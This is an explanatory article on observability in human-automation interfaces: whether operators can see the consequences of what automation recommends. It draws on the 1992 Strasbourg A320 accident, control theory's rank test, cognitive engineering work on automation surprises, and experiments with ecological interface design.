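# Observability in human-automation interfaces: whether operators can see the consequences of what an autonomous system recommends

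## Automation that recommends, and the operator who must judge it

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people work with machines that have taken over part of a job. These machines often recommend actions. For example, planning software may propose a new route to a pilot or a treatment to a doctor. The operator, the person who accepts, changes or rejects each proposal, remains responsible for the work and can direct or override the automation. To judge a proposal, the operator must judge its consequences. Cognitive engineers, who design technology around the thinking a job demands, call an interface observable when it lets the operator see those consequences.

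### The accident near Strasbourg

Consequences can stay hidden from the operator even when the automation recommends nothing. On the night of 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg, hit a mountain in cloud about ten nautical miles short of the runway. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. A French commission investigated for 22 months and approved its report unanimously in November 1993. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) holds the original, *Accident survenu le 20 janvier 1992 près du Mont Sainte-Odile*, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has published an English translation (FAA, 2022), with some chapters as separate documents.

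The crew had planned a different approach but learned late that it would mean a delay. They changed their plan and accepted radar guidance that left them to one side of the approach path. Neither pilot knew the aircraft well. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61, according to FAA's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (2022). While both worked on lining the aircraft up, the captain started the descent at the right place, 11 nautical miles from Strasbourg's radio beacon. The aircraft should then have descended at about 800 feet a minute, but it descended at 3,300.

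A pilot could set the A320's autopilot to descend at a slope in degrees (flight path angle mode) or at a rate in feet per minute (vertical speed mode). The rate equals the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the slope angle, so at 140 knots (about 14,200 feet a minute) a slope of 3.3 degrees gives roughly 820 feet a minute. The two modes shared one knob and one display window, and a push-button some distance from the knob switched between them. According to FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the agency's account of the accident, a slope of 3.3 degrees down appeared in the window as "-3.3", while a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "-33" because the display left off the last two zeros. The numerals were three times as large as the letters that named the active mode. The commission judged that once a pilot had confused the two values, looking at the number would almost never reveal the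 error.

The captain had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees, which is a striking coincidence, but the investigators could not establish the reason for the descent rate "with any degree of certainty", according to FAA's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (2022), the commission's chapter on causes. They rated two explanations "quite probable". In one, the captain believed that he was in flight path angle mode, either because he forgot to switch or because he pressed an identical button nearby that changed the altitude reading from feet to metres. In the other, he knew that he was in vertical speed mode but dialled in "33" from memory of the briefing, without checking what the number now meant. They called a fault in the panel "very improbable", although one such fault occurred in another A320 eight months later. The FAA account uses stronger wording than the commission, describing a crew error over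 the mode as "highly probable". Within a month of the accident, the French civil aviation authority had acted to warn operators that pilots might confuse the two modes, according to FAA's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (2022).

Whichever explanation is right, the crew had up to a minute to notice but did not. The cockpit displayed the descent rate, and the commission estimated that the vertical speed scale turned amber some 40 seconds before impact. But the scale's needle stopped at 2,000 feet a minute, and beyond that the pilot had to read the rate from two digits. The captain reacted to the rising airspeed by extending the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact, apparently without asking why the speed was rising.

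Two other displays helped even less. The flight director, a pair of crossed bars that guides the pilot towards the selected target, was centred, which pilots read as a sign that all is well. The bars correctly showed that the aircraft was meeting its target, but not how that target related to the approach path or the ground. The navigation display showed a detailed map of the route from above, with no side view and no terrain.

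Besides the displays, the commission listed poor cross-checking between the pilots, omitted call-outs, the late change of plan and the lack of a ground proximity warning system among the factors in the accident. It found no major failure in how the instruments presented the vertical path, but it said the presentation suited a crew that already knew what the aircraft was doing and could not adequately warn one that was mistaken. Later versions of the panel show all four digits, "-3300".

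The crew at Strasbourg chose and entered the target without advice from a machine, and on the likelier explanations the autopilot did exactly what they had told it to do. The case therefore illustrates an unseen consequence rather than a bad recommendation. An operator who approves a machine's plan may also fail to see its consequences, and has the added disadvantage that someone or something else chose the target.

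### Supervising a machine

In supervisory control, such as flying on autopilot, a person sets goals for an automatic system, monitors it and steps in if necessary, while the system handles moment-to-moment control. Failures of this arrangement helped to create cognitive engineering, which Gersh, McKneely and Remington (2005), in *Cognitive Engineering*, trace to the early 1980s. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, analysts found that the control room's displays and controls had not helped staff quickly recognise the plant's state or how to make it safe. In aviation, automated flight decks reduced accidents overall, but a new pattern of accidents emerged in which crews misused the automation.

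A supervisor cannot watch everything all the time and fills the gaps with a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves and what it will do next. Every operator settles somewhere between checking the system too little and checking it too much. The Strasbourg commission, in the FAA translation, discusses this in terms of confidence. A pilot with a lot of confidence in a system checks it rarely and may miss what is really happening, while a pilot with little confidence checks it constantly and runs out of attention.

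The mental model also affects what a person notices. People readily notice a signal that fits the model and often explain away one that contradicts it. This is why the commission declined to say that a ground proximity warning would have saved the flight. In its simulation, the first useful alarm came about 18 seconds before impact, and a crew would have needed only around 13 to react and stop the descent. But other crews had flown into the ground with the alarm sounding, convinced that it was false.

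Engineers call it an automation surprise when a system does something that its operator did not expect and cannot at first explain. The system may be working as designed. The Strasbourg captain had a similar experience less than seven weeks before the accident. On 4 December 1991 he was levelling off another A320 when its rate of descent, normal at first, grew towards 5,000 feet a minute. He noticed and overpowered the autopilot to hold his cleared altitude. The airline and the manufacturer could not explain the event, and according to BEA two possible explanations remained, wind shear and the pilot's own use of the airbrakes. The voice recording from the January flight contains no sign of surprise from either pilot, apart from one ambiguous remark by the captain about watching the descent.

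Such mismatches have continued since. Woods's lecture slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025) summarise a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. In some, the cues were too ambiguous for the crew to diagnose what the automation was doing wrong. In others, a change in the automation's configuration was hard or impossible to see, or one automatic system masked the misbehaviour of another. Because the re-analysis covers only cases in which something went wrong, it can show what forms these problems take but not how common they are.

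### Where a recommendation fits

An autopilot and a planner that gives advice automate different parts of a job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can do into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Suppose a storm closes an airliner's destination. Software might collect weather reports from the airports within range (the first stage), calculate how much fuel would remain on arrival at each (the second), recommend one of them (the third), and fly the aircraft there once the pilot agrees (the fourth). At Strasbourg the pilots made the decisions and the autopilot worked at the fourth stage, flying the aircraft.

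The third stage can be automated to different degrees. Software can list every option, cut the list to a few, or suggest just one. It can wait for approval, or go ahead unless the operator objects within a set time. A decision support system, a program that supplies information or advice and leaves the choice to a person, is towards the less automated end of this range. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age* traces the definition to a 1971 article by Gorry and Scott Morton.

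Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. Recommendation is a good example. Operators who plan for themselves examine the situation, think of options and compare them, so they know what they turned down and why. An operator who receives a finished proposal has none of this knowledge unless the interface supplies it. The operator must still judge the proposal, which is in some ways harder than planning. This means working out how the software represented the situation, where its plan would lead and whether a better plan was available, sometimes within seconds. Redoing the analysis would take as long as planning unaided, which defeats the purpose of the software. Accepting the proposal on trust is quick, but it is over-reliance when the operator should have rejected the proposal.

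If the software is nearly always right and its mistakes are easy to undo, a glance at its recommendation is probably enough. The problem arises in work where mistakes are serious and conditions sometimes differ from anything the designers foresaw.

The operator also remains responsible for the result. Airline crews answer for the safety of a flight even while the automation has much of the authority over it. Elish (2019) argues that when complex automated systems fail, people may blame a human who had little control over what the system did. The Strasbourg commission explicitly did not try to establish fault, but the mismatch between responsibility and control matters for design whoever gets the blame. If the operator cannot see what a plan will do, requiring their approval adds very little safety.

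### Replacing the decision maker or supporting one

How much an interface has to show depends on what its designers want the person to do. They may want to replace the human decision maker as far as the technology allows, leaving an operator to handle the rest, or to support a decision maker who stays in charge. The Strasbourg accident can be used to argue for either approach. Under the likelier explanations, a pilot set the wrong value, and an aircraft that worked out its own descent would not have confused degrees with feet. But the autopilot also held to a target that any pilot would have rejected after seeing where it led.

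Behymer and Flach (2016), in *From Autonomous Systems to Sociotechnical Systems*, favour automation that supports people, and they see the goal of design as integrating human and technical abilities into one system that works well as a whole. In their model, as described in a commentary by the design consultancy Dubberly Design Office, people and automated agents each perceive the work, act on it and communicate with one another. The quality of this communication determines how well the whole system can perceive and control. The case for joining them rests on what cyberneticians call variety, roughly the range of disturbances a system can absorb. Any automated system can meet a disturbance outside its range, and people then have to help. A person and a machine that coordinate well can handle a wider range of disturbances than either could alone.

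Two objections in the same commentary bear directly on recommendations. First, the model leaves out goals, although people in most professional work must agree on their goals before pursuing them. This matters here because a plan is good or bad only in relation to some goal. Second, the model calls for "rich" communication without explaining how to achieve it. A designer could take "rich" as licence to put any amount of data on a screen. The wider field has no settled method either. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, observed that engineers had recognised the problem of dividing roles between people and computers more than 60 years earlier but had made little progress on it.

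Replacing the operator is sometimes the better aim, particularly where conditions stay within what the software can handle and a person would only add delay. But when a system recommends an action and waits for the operator to decide, its designers must work out what the operator needs to see to judge that action.

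## What observability means

The control theorist Rudolf Kalman introduced observability as a mathematical term around 1960. In his sense, a system is observable if its measured outputs are enough to work out what is happening inside it. Cognitive engineers later used the word for whether an operator looking at a display can see what matters in time to act on it. An operator may be unable to do this even when the display shows enough measurements to work out the system's state.

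### The test in control theory

Control theory is the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. The state of such a system is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, fixes everything the system will do next. For a linear system, engineers write

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx$$

where $x$ is the state (a list of $n$ numbers), $u$ stands for the inputs and $y$ for the outputs, meaning whatever the instruments show. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes by itself, $B$ how the inputs change it, and $C$ which parts or combinations of the state reach the instruments. The system is observable if someone who knows the three matrices and the inputs, and who records $y$ for a while, can calculate the whole of $x$.

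A single reading is rarely enough, because there are usually fewer instruments than state variables. But the way a reading changes carries information too. Leave out the inputs, whose effect the observer can calculate and subtract. The reading is then $Cx$, its rate of change is $CAx$, the rate of change of that is $CA^2x$, and so on. Stacking the matrices gives

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{bmatrix}$$

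If this matrix has rank $n$, meaning that $n$ of its rows are linearly independent, only one state fits the record. If the rank is lower, different states produce the same record, so they cannot be distinguished from it. Rows beyond $CA^{n-1}$ would not raise the rank, because $A^n$ and all higher powers of $A$ are linear combinations of the lower ones.

Take an aircraft with two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, and let the pilot's input be vertical acceleration. Altitude changes at the vertical speed, and without input the vertical speed stays constant, so

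$$x = \begin{bmatrix} \text{altitude} \\ \text{vertical speed} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

A display of altitude alone has $C = [1 \;\; 0]$ and $CA = [0 \;\; 1]$. These rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and the aircraft is observable. Vertical speed is the rate at which the altitude reading changes. A display of vertical speed alone has $C = [0 \;\; 1]$ and $CA = [0 \;\; 0]$, so the rank is 1. Adding up vertical speed over time gives the height the aircraft has lost, but not the height it started from. An aircraft at 10,000 feet and another at 3,000 feet, both descending at 800 feet a minute, produce the same readings, although the lower one is less than four minutes from sea level.

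The A320 that crashed near Strasbourg displayed both quantities, so it passes this test. But the test cannot detect that a display is missing a variable if the model is missing it too, and this model does not include the height of the ground.

### Choosing which quantities to display

Because $C$ represents what the instruments show, a designer can choose it. In *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest set of displayed quantities that would let an operator carry out a given task. Their operator needs to know only the part of the state that is relevant to the task and how that part is changing, whereas Kalman required the observer to recover the whole state.

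The "user information index" measures how much an operator can recover. It is the rank of a matrix much like Kalman's, but this matrix includes rates of change only up to the point just before the inputs enter the calculation, so the operator does not have to know what the automation is commanding. In the aircraft example, the index is again 2 for altitude and 1 for vertical speed. A display contains enough information if adding the task's own quantities to it would leave the index unchanged, because the operator could already work those quantities out.

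Their small example is a robot that moves along a line and carries a camera that can turn. The state consists of position, velocity, acceleration and camera heading, and the task is to keep the velocity above a minimum. Displaying position alone is enough because its rate of change is the velocity, but neither acceleration alone nor heading alone is enough. Of the 15 possible combinations of these variables that could be displayed, 12 contain enough information.

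The display must also let operators recover more of the state when they trust the automation less. At the lowest level of trust, the robot's operator must be able to recover all four state variables, and the smallest display that allows this shows position and heading.

Vinod and colleagues also applied the method to a standard model of a power grid with 54 generators, where the operator's task is to maintain the flow of power to one point. In normal operation, the operator can't infer anything about the other generators from a reading of one. An operator with high trust needs readings from the 17 generators that affect the task, one with moderate trust needs 22, and one with no trust needs all 54. When every second generator is out of action, the operator can infer something about other parts of the network from readings of one part, and the numbers needed fall to 15 for high trust, 17 for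 moderate trust and 28 for no trust.

The method depends on three strong assumptions. The first is that the operator can reconstruct the displayed quantities, their rates of change and any linear combination of them, but cannot add up a rate over time. The second is that the designer will present the information in a form that suits people, which the method does not address. The third is that the automation correctly follows the operator's instructions, so the operator can safely leave to it whatever the display does not reveal. The results come from calculations on models, without trials by operators.

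With the 15-reading display, the operator would have to infer what the two missing generators are doing from changes in the others, which is easy for a computer but hardly something a person can do by eye. The assumption that the automation works correctly is also awkward where a person has to judge its recommendations, since the person is there partly in case it is wrong. The trust condition is meant for operators who trust too little, and Vinod and colleagues leave excessive trust for later work. As it stands, the operators who check least would get the shortest display. That display would still cover the task as the designer defined it, but if the designer defined the task as holding a descent rate, the display could again leave out the ground.

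### Data that nobody can use in time

If the Strasbourg crew had had only an altimeter, they could still have worked out their vertical speed, as the rank test shows. At 3,300 feet a minute an aircraft loses 55 feet every second, while on the planned slope it would have lost about 14. To tell these apart, a pilot could read the altimeter, wait ten seconds, read it again, and subtract, getting 550 feet instead of about 140. The planned slope loses about 350 feet per nautical mile, so the pilot would also need the ground speed to compare the result with it. The crew had at most a minute and were busy lining the aircraft up with the runway. Above all, a pilot would start this calculation only after suspecting that something was wrong.

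To cognitive engineers, a display can have complete data and still have low observability. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use the term for the mental work needed to get meaning out of the available data. They distinguish it from data availability, "the mere presence of data in some form in some location". Observability in this sense depends on the data, the person and the circumstances together, so a panel that works for a crew with plenty of time might not work for one that is rushed.

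Their main example is the flight mode annunciations in real cockpits, which are short labels on a pilot's main display that name the automation's active modes. The labels are always visible, but in their research on airline crews, Woods and Sarter found that pilots generally discovered a misunderstanding with the automation from the aircraft's odd behavior, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and not from the displays. One pilot remarked that changes could always creep in unless you stared at the display. Telling pilots to look harder generally did not work, and Woods and Sarter doubted that small improvements to the labels would help much.

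Their "critical test" of observability is whether the displays help people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. This is a much harder standard than Kalman's. An observer in control theory continuously calculates quantities that were specified in advance. An operator has to divide attention among several jobs, and a good display draws attention to a problem that the operator did not know to look for.

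To meet that standard, Woods and Sarter wanted displays that highlight changes, show what should happen next and when, and let a pilot spot an abnormal pattern at a glance, without reading and combining separate values. They considered the moving map, which shows the route ahead from above, an excellent example for horizontal navigation. An equivalent for vertical navigation was harder to design, and the industry had not yet developed one, so the Strasbourg crew had flown without it.

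The same report describes the problem of automation that silently compensates for trouble. If ice builds up unevenly on the wings, an autopilot may hold the aircraft steady until it reaches the limit of what it can correct, and the crew then suddenly has to take over an aircraft that is difficult to fly. An alarm at the limit comes too late, but a sound at every correction would be a constant distraction. Woods and Sarter recommend a signal that grows as the automation works harder. They also warn against adding a new alarm for each problem as it arises, because this gives the crew more data to sort through when it has the least time.

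### Seeing what the automation will do, and redirecting it

The field's best-known definition of observability concerns the automation itself. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue that designers must build two basic properties into automated systems from the start. One is observability, which means people can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next "relative to the state of the process". The other is directability, which means people can redirect the automation smoothly when they see a need to.

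The phrase about the state of the process matters because a pilot who is told only that the autopilot is "descending at 3,300 feet a minute" has no reason to act. "Descending four times as steeply as planned, towards high ground" gives the pilot a reason by relating the descent to the flight.

An operator may need to see both the world and the automation's model of it. Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, call automation literal-minded when it cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. Such a system can do harm by taking actions that fit its model but not the real situation. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor had indicated that it was too high. Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed before the first crash,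 so the crew on that flight had little chance of understanding what was happening.

By the second crash, pilots knew about the software, but knowing what it was doing was of little use without an effective way to stop it and recover. The crew switched off the electric system it worked through, but at that speed the force of the air was too great for them to turn the manual wheel that should have restored control. When they switched the electric system back on, the software pushed the nose down again.

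Woods and Sarter make the same argument about software that solves problems for people. Operators who can see its reasoning but cannot influence it may be able to identify what is wrong with a solution but have no remedy except to take over completely. They must then do the whole job without the software's help, possibly in a worsening situation. Suppose a planner recommends an airport for a diverted flight and the pilot sees that the runway is too short. If the planner has only "accept" and "reject" buttons, the pilot has to start again by hand. A more directable planner would let the pilot rule out short runways and ask for a new plan.

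Directability without observability is no better. The Strasbourg crew could have changed the descent rate in seconds by turning a knob, but did not realise they needed to.

### Goals, limits and the need to probe

Whether the state of a plant or an airspace is good or bad depends on how close it is to a limit or how far it is from a goal. Flach, Carroll and colleagues (2015) build this into their definition of observability in *Striving for safety*. They study sociotechnical systems, meaning organisations in which people and technology depend on one another, and define observability as how well the parts of such a system combine information to judge its state against local and global constraints. They pair it with controllability, another term from control theory, which is the ability to move the system from one state to another.

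One of their cases involves no automation. Many fast-food restaurants clean their floors with enzyme-based products that work only in cold water, because heat deactivates the enzymes. In earlier research by Verma and colleagues, 25 of 36 restaurants used these products, but 62% of the employees who used them reported mixing them with warm or hot water, as most people would. Poorly cleaned floors are slippery, but a single restaurant has few falls, and each is easy to blame on carelessness. The pattern appears only in data combined from many restaurants. The researchers found the water problem by accident while studying slip-resistant shoes.

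The restaurant managers could have watched every floor in their own building and still missed the problem, so what an operator can observe depends on the scale of the information as well as its form. Similarly, an operator who approves one recommendation at a time may miss a small software error that shows only over hundreds of cases.

Flach and colleagues also argue that observing sometimes requires acting. A driver who suspects ice may tap the brakes to find out how slippery the road is. In simple linear systems, engineers can design the part that estimates the state separately from the part that controls it. In a complex organisation, estimation and control depend on each other, because managers learn what is wrong partly from how people react to their attempts to fix it.

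This account uses control theory as a guide to thinking but gives no way to calculate how observable a workplace is. Flach and colleagues say they are not proposing analytic models, which they expect would be complex enough to surprise people as much as the systems themselves do. Their version covers goals and limits that the rank test leaves out, but engineers could not use it to settle a disagreement about a display.

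### How far the term extends

Authors disagree about whether observability includes the future. Christoffersen and Woods include it. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, writing about teams of people and robots, treat predictability as a separate requirement alongside observability and directability. By predictability they mean that each party can predict the others' actions well enough to rely on them when planning its own. The triad is now common enough to have an abbreviation, OPD, which appears in Innaxis' *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023).

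In Johnson and colleagues' version, all three properties apply in both directions. A robot should make its status and its knowledge of the task visible to its human partner, and it should also be able to detect and interpret the partner's signals. By the same logic, diversion software that can't learn from the pilot about a sick passenger will rank the airports badly, however clearly it displays them. Johnson and colleagues also caution designers to provide enough of each property, not as much as possible, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

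*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) separates observability from related ideas in yet another way. Written for MITRE, a US non-profit that advises government, it sets out ten themes for designers. It defines observability as insight into what an automated partner is doing relative to progress on the task, including the information and calculations behind its recommendations. It treats predictability as a forward-looking extension of observability, and places comparing possible courses of action by their consequences under another theme, called exploring the solution space.

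An interface could satisfy the guide's definition of observability by showing how a planner reached its recommendation, without showing what the recommended plan would lead to or how the alternatives compare. The guide asks for those things under other headings, so a designer who follows all of it will provide them. But someone who reads that a system "supports observability" cannot tell whether its operators can see the consequences of what it recommends. For judging recommendations, it is more useful to define observability broadly, so that it covers the state of the work, what the automation is doing and will do, and what the available actions would lead to, all in relation to the operator's goals.

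### Transparency, explainability and software observability

Transparency is narrower than observability in this broad sense, because it covers only the automation's own intentions, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. A weather radar picture lets a pilot see a storm but shows nothing about how the planning software works. The software may also display its reasons for a route when the pilot has no view of the storm. Operators usually need both kinds of information to judge a recommendation, because a clear account of the machine's reasoning is hard to check without some independent view of the situation.

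Explainability is narrower still. A system is explainable if someone can give reasons for its output that a person understands. "This airport leaves the most fuel in reserve" is a good explanation and may be true, but it leaves out the length of the runway. An explanation can also come after the event, when it may satisfy an investigator but is too late for the operator.

Software engineers took the word "observability" from control theory, but in their industry it usually refers to products for monitoring computer systems. *The perils of outcome-based analysis*, a post on the software engineering blog Surfing Complexity, describes these products as tools for collecting, querying and visualising signals. Much of this is what Woods and Sarter call data availability. An engineer may have millions of log entries to search during an outage and still be unable to see what is wrong.

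Surfing Complexity's *Why you can't buy an observability solution off the shelf* (2023) argues that buying the tools provides at best a platform, because the quality of the result depends on the model of the system built into the displays and on how well the displays suit human thinking and perception. It adds that cognitive systems engineering has worked on these questions since the 1980s but remains largely unknown in the technology industry. The blogger wants displays that connect a system's purpose to its subsystems and then to the details of its components. Designers of ecological interfaces, which make the constraints of the work directly visible, start from the same kind of hierarchy.

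## How a display can show which actions are possible

Ecological interface design is a method for deciding what a display must contain and how to draw it. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed it around 1990 for process plants such as power stations. The designer first identifies the constraints of the work domain, which are the limits on what actions are possible or acceptable, and then shows them on the screen. The operator can then see where a recommended action lies relative to those limits.

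### Starting from the work instead of a list of events

Designers of control rooms used to pick a set of likely events, such as a leak or a pump failure, and work out what an operator would need to see to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, point out that this cannot prepare operators for events the designers did not think of. They divide events into three classes. Familiar events happen often, and operators know how to handle them. Unfamiliar but anticipated events are rare, but designers have supplied a remedy, such as a procedure, an automatic controller or a decision support system. Unanticipated events have no ready-made remedy, so the operator has to improvise. Earlier reviews at Risø, the Danish national laboratory where Rasmussen worked, covered 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents, and traced the errors that caused accidents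 to unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated.

By this classification, a planner that recommends actions is a way to handle anticipated events. It may keep recommending actions during an unanticipated event, and a display built from the same list of anticipated events may lack the information operators need to see that a recommendation is wrong.

Vicente and Rasmussen's alternative relies on relations that hold when a plant is working. If five litres of water a second flow into a tank and five flow out, the level stays the same. A fault breaks at least one of these relations. If the level falls while the two flows are equal, water is escaping somewhere (or an instrument is wrong). An operator who sees the level and the outflow but not the inflow can't tell a leak from a drop in supply, so the display needs to show every variable in the relation. Because nobody knows in advance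 which relation will break, it also needs to show all the relations that matter to the goals.

### A small plant at five levels

To find these relations, designers use work domain analysis, which usually produces an abstraction hierarchy. The hierarchy describes the same system at different levels, from its purposes down to its hardware. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, work through one for DURESS, a simulated plant they used for research. DURESS has two reservoirs. The operator must keep one at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C, with enough water in each to meet external demand. Two supply lines, each with a pump and three valves, can feed either reservoir, and each reservoir has a heater.

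| Level | What it describes | Reservoir 1 in DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Meet the demand for water; keep it at 40 °C |
| Abstract function | The laws and priorities that govern the purposes | Balances of mass and energy: what enters, what is stored, what leaves |
| Generalised function | The processes needed, whatever the equipment | Supplying, storing and removing water; heating and cooling |
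| Physical function | The equipment and its settings | Valves, pumps, heater, reservoir |
| Physical form | Where the equipment is and what it looks like | Layout of the pipes and components |

Moving up a level explains why something is there, and moving down explains how it is done. For example, the valve from supply line A to reservoir 1 is there to supply water, which replaces the mass that flows out, so the reservoir can keep meeting demand. An operator who wants to restore the temperature can move down the levels to see how, from changing the balance of energy or mass, to heating or cooling the water, to adjusting the heater or a valve.

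The valve also has a second path to the top, through the energy balance. The incoming water is cold, so opening the valve changes the temperature as well as the level. If the reservoir holds 100 kg of water at 40 °C and the operator adds 10 kg at 10 °C, the mixture will be at (100 × 40 + 10 × 10) / 110, or about 37.3 °C. If software recommended opening the valve to raise the level, an operator who could see only the level would approve the recommendation and then find the temperature falling.

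This side effect is unavoidable, because temperature depends on energy per unit of mass. Other side effects result from the plant designers' choices. Because both supply lines can feed both reservoirs, adjusting one line to serve reservoir 1 can alter the flow to reservoir 2. Separate lines would prevent this, but then a blocked pump would cut off a reservoir, whereas in DURESS the other line can take over.

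The hierarchy lists the available means and the ends they serve, with no sequence of steps, and the operator chooses among them. Designers who start from a task analysis typically find one way of doing each job and arrange the display around it, which can make other ways harder. The hierarchy keeps the alternatives in view, which helps operators judge recommendations.

### Turning equations into shapes

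The hierarchy determines what the display should show but not how to draw it. For that, Vicente and Rasmussen turned to James Gibson, a psychologist of perception, who used "affordance" to mean an action that the surroundings make possible for a person or animal. A chair affords sitting, and people can see this without measuring the chair. Someone with only a ruler would need many measurements and a lot of geometry to reach the same conclusion.

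A traditional control room has one indicator for each sensor, so the operator has to work out from separate readings which actions are possible. Vicente and Rasmussen compare this to tying a pair of shoes by typing commands to two robot arms while watching 15 gauges that show the coordinates of the laces, the arms and the shoe, where even a broken lace would be hard to notice.

Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of behaviour. In skill-based behaviour, a practised person acts almost automatically, as when steering a car. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar cue prompts a known response. In knowledge-based behaviour, a person reasons from an understanding of how the system works. Skills and rules are fast but depend on familiarity, while reasoning can deal with new situations but is slow and prone to error. A good display lets operators use skills and rules when these are enough, and shows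 the relations operators need for reasoning when skills and rules are not enough.

Part of the evidence for relying on perception comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who had people judge an object's size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got exactly the right answer by arithmetic, but their answers were spread more than ten times as widely as those of people judging by eye, who were rarely exact but never far off. Vicente and Rasmussen caution that perception is not always better. They argue that it suits experienced operators who use the same display every day.

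In DURESS, the mass balance for a reservoir is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{W_i - W_o}{\rho}$$

where $V$ is the volume of water, $W_i$ and $W_o$ are the mass flowing in and out each second, and $\rho$ is the density of water. The ecological display draws the inflow as a bar at the top and the outflow as a bar at the bottom, with a line joining their ends. If the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level is steady. If the bottom bar is longer, the line leans and the level is falling, and the more it leans the faster the level falls. The energy balance has a similar graphic.

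A third graphic connects the two balances. The temperature of the water is

$$T = \frac{E}{V \rho c_p}$$

where $E$ is the stored energy and $c_p$ is the heat capacity of water. On the screen, a line runs across from the energy scale, meets a diagonal and drops to the temperature scale. More water makes the diagonal steeper, so the same energy leads to a lower temperature.

These shapes also help an operator trace a fault. Suppose the temperature of reservoir 1 changes unexpectedly. If the slope of the diagonal has changed, the cause is in the mass balance. Otherwise, the operator can check the energy balance to see whether the input or the output has changed. If the input has changed, the operator can then check whether the heater or the incoming water is responsible. A blocked valve is easier to find because the display shows it set to open with no water flowing through it. The operator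 can change a setting by dragging a pointer on the same display.

### Experiments with the water tanks

In the 1990s, Vicente, Klaus Christoffersen and others tested this approach on DURESS II, a later version of the simulation. *Supporting operator problem solving through ecological interface design* (Vicente, Christoffersen and Pereklita, 1995) reports two experiments. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month study in which people started up, tuned and shut down the plant and dealt with routine and unusual faults. The studies usually compared a diagram of pipes and equipment, the standard format in industry, with a display that added the functional levels of the hierarchy.

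In the early 2000s Hajdukiewicz and Vicente, in *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change*, wrote that studies with unfamiliar faults had consistently favoured the ecological display. But they argued that people who do better with a display when something unusual happens may do better with it all the time. To show that a display helps people adapt, an experiment has to show that performance drops less with that display when conditions change. Faults are also hard to compare in an interactive simulation, because the same broken valve can be a serious problem for one participant and make no difference to another who wasn't using it.

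Their first experiment dealt with both problems. Sixteen engineering students, eight per display, each operated the plant for about 25 hours. In each of 80 trials, they had to start it up and hold both temperatures and both outflows on target for five minutes. For the last 20 trials, the experimenters changed how quickly the equipment responded, from ten times faster than normal to ten times slower, without changing the targets.

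After the change, completion times rose by 43% with the physical display and by 24% with the display that added functional information, a statistically significant difference. The group with the added information had also been faster under normal conditions. After first reaching the targets, the students with the physical display took 112% longer than before to settle there, while the others took 58% longer. The time to first reach the targets rose about equally in both groups (99% and 93%), and the change had no significant effect on how often they overshot. Under normal conditions, the students with the physical display strayed less far from the targets than the others did.

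Hajdukiewicz and Vicente expected students with the functional display to keep the flows of mass and energy consistent while varying the valve settings to suit the conditions. They expected the other group to repeat fixed settings. The measurements differed in the expected direction, but the difference was not significant with eight students in each group. The students' written instructions for running the plant fit the explanation better. Four of the eight students with the functional display described different methods for normal, slow and fast equipment, and none of the others did.

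Two students with the physical display still did well. They had discovered that the right heater setting was a simple multiple of the outflow, equal to it for one reservoir and a third of it for the other. People can evidently work out a hidden relation for themselves when it is this simple, but few real plants have relations this simple.

The functional display contained more information as well as better graphics, so this experiment cannot separate their effects. In a second experiment, 16 other students all used the functional display. For the last 20 trials, the experimenters unpredictably changed the scales on the mass and energy graphics for eight students and on the individual components for the other eight. With scrambled graphics, a vertical line no longer meant that the flows were equal, although the display still showed the numbers needed to work this out. Completion times rose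 by 33% in the group with scrambled graphics and by 14% in the group with scrambled components. The 33% rise suggests that the students had been relying on the shapes. But two of the eight students with scrambled graphics were hardly affected, and they too reported using calculations.

### A test with nuclear operators

Running a nuclear control room is very different from students running two water tanks. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator of their own type of plant. Six crews took part, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern only the six turbine operators.

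Each crew worked through six scenarios, two each with traditional, advanced and ecological displays. The traditional displays were computer versions of the plant's original wall panels. The advanced ones kept the panels' diagrams but added some graphics and short trend lines. The plant's written procedures covered the problem in only half of the scenarios. A process expert watched and awarded points for actions that specialists had defined beforehand, scoring the minutes before the first alarm separately from the time after it.

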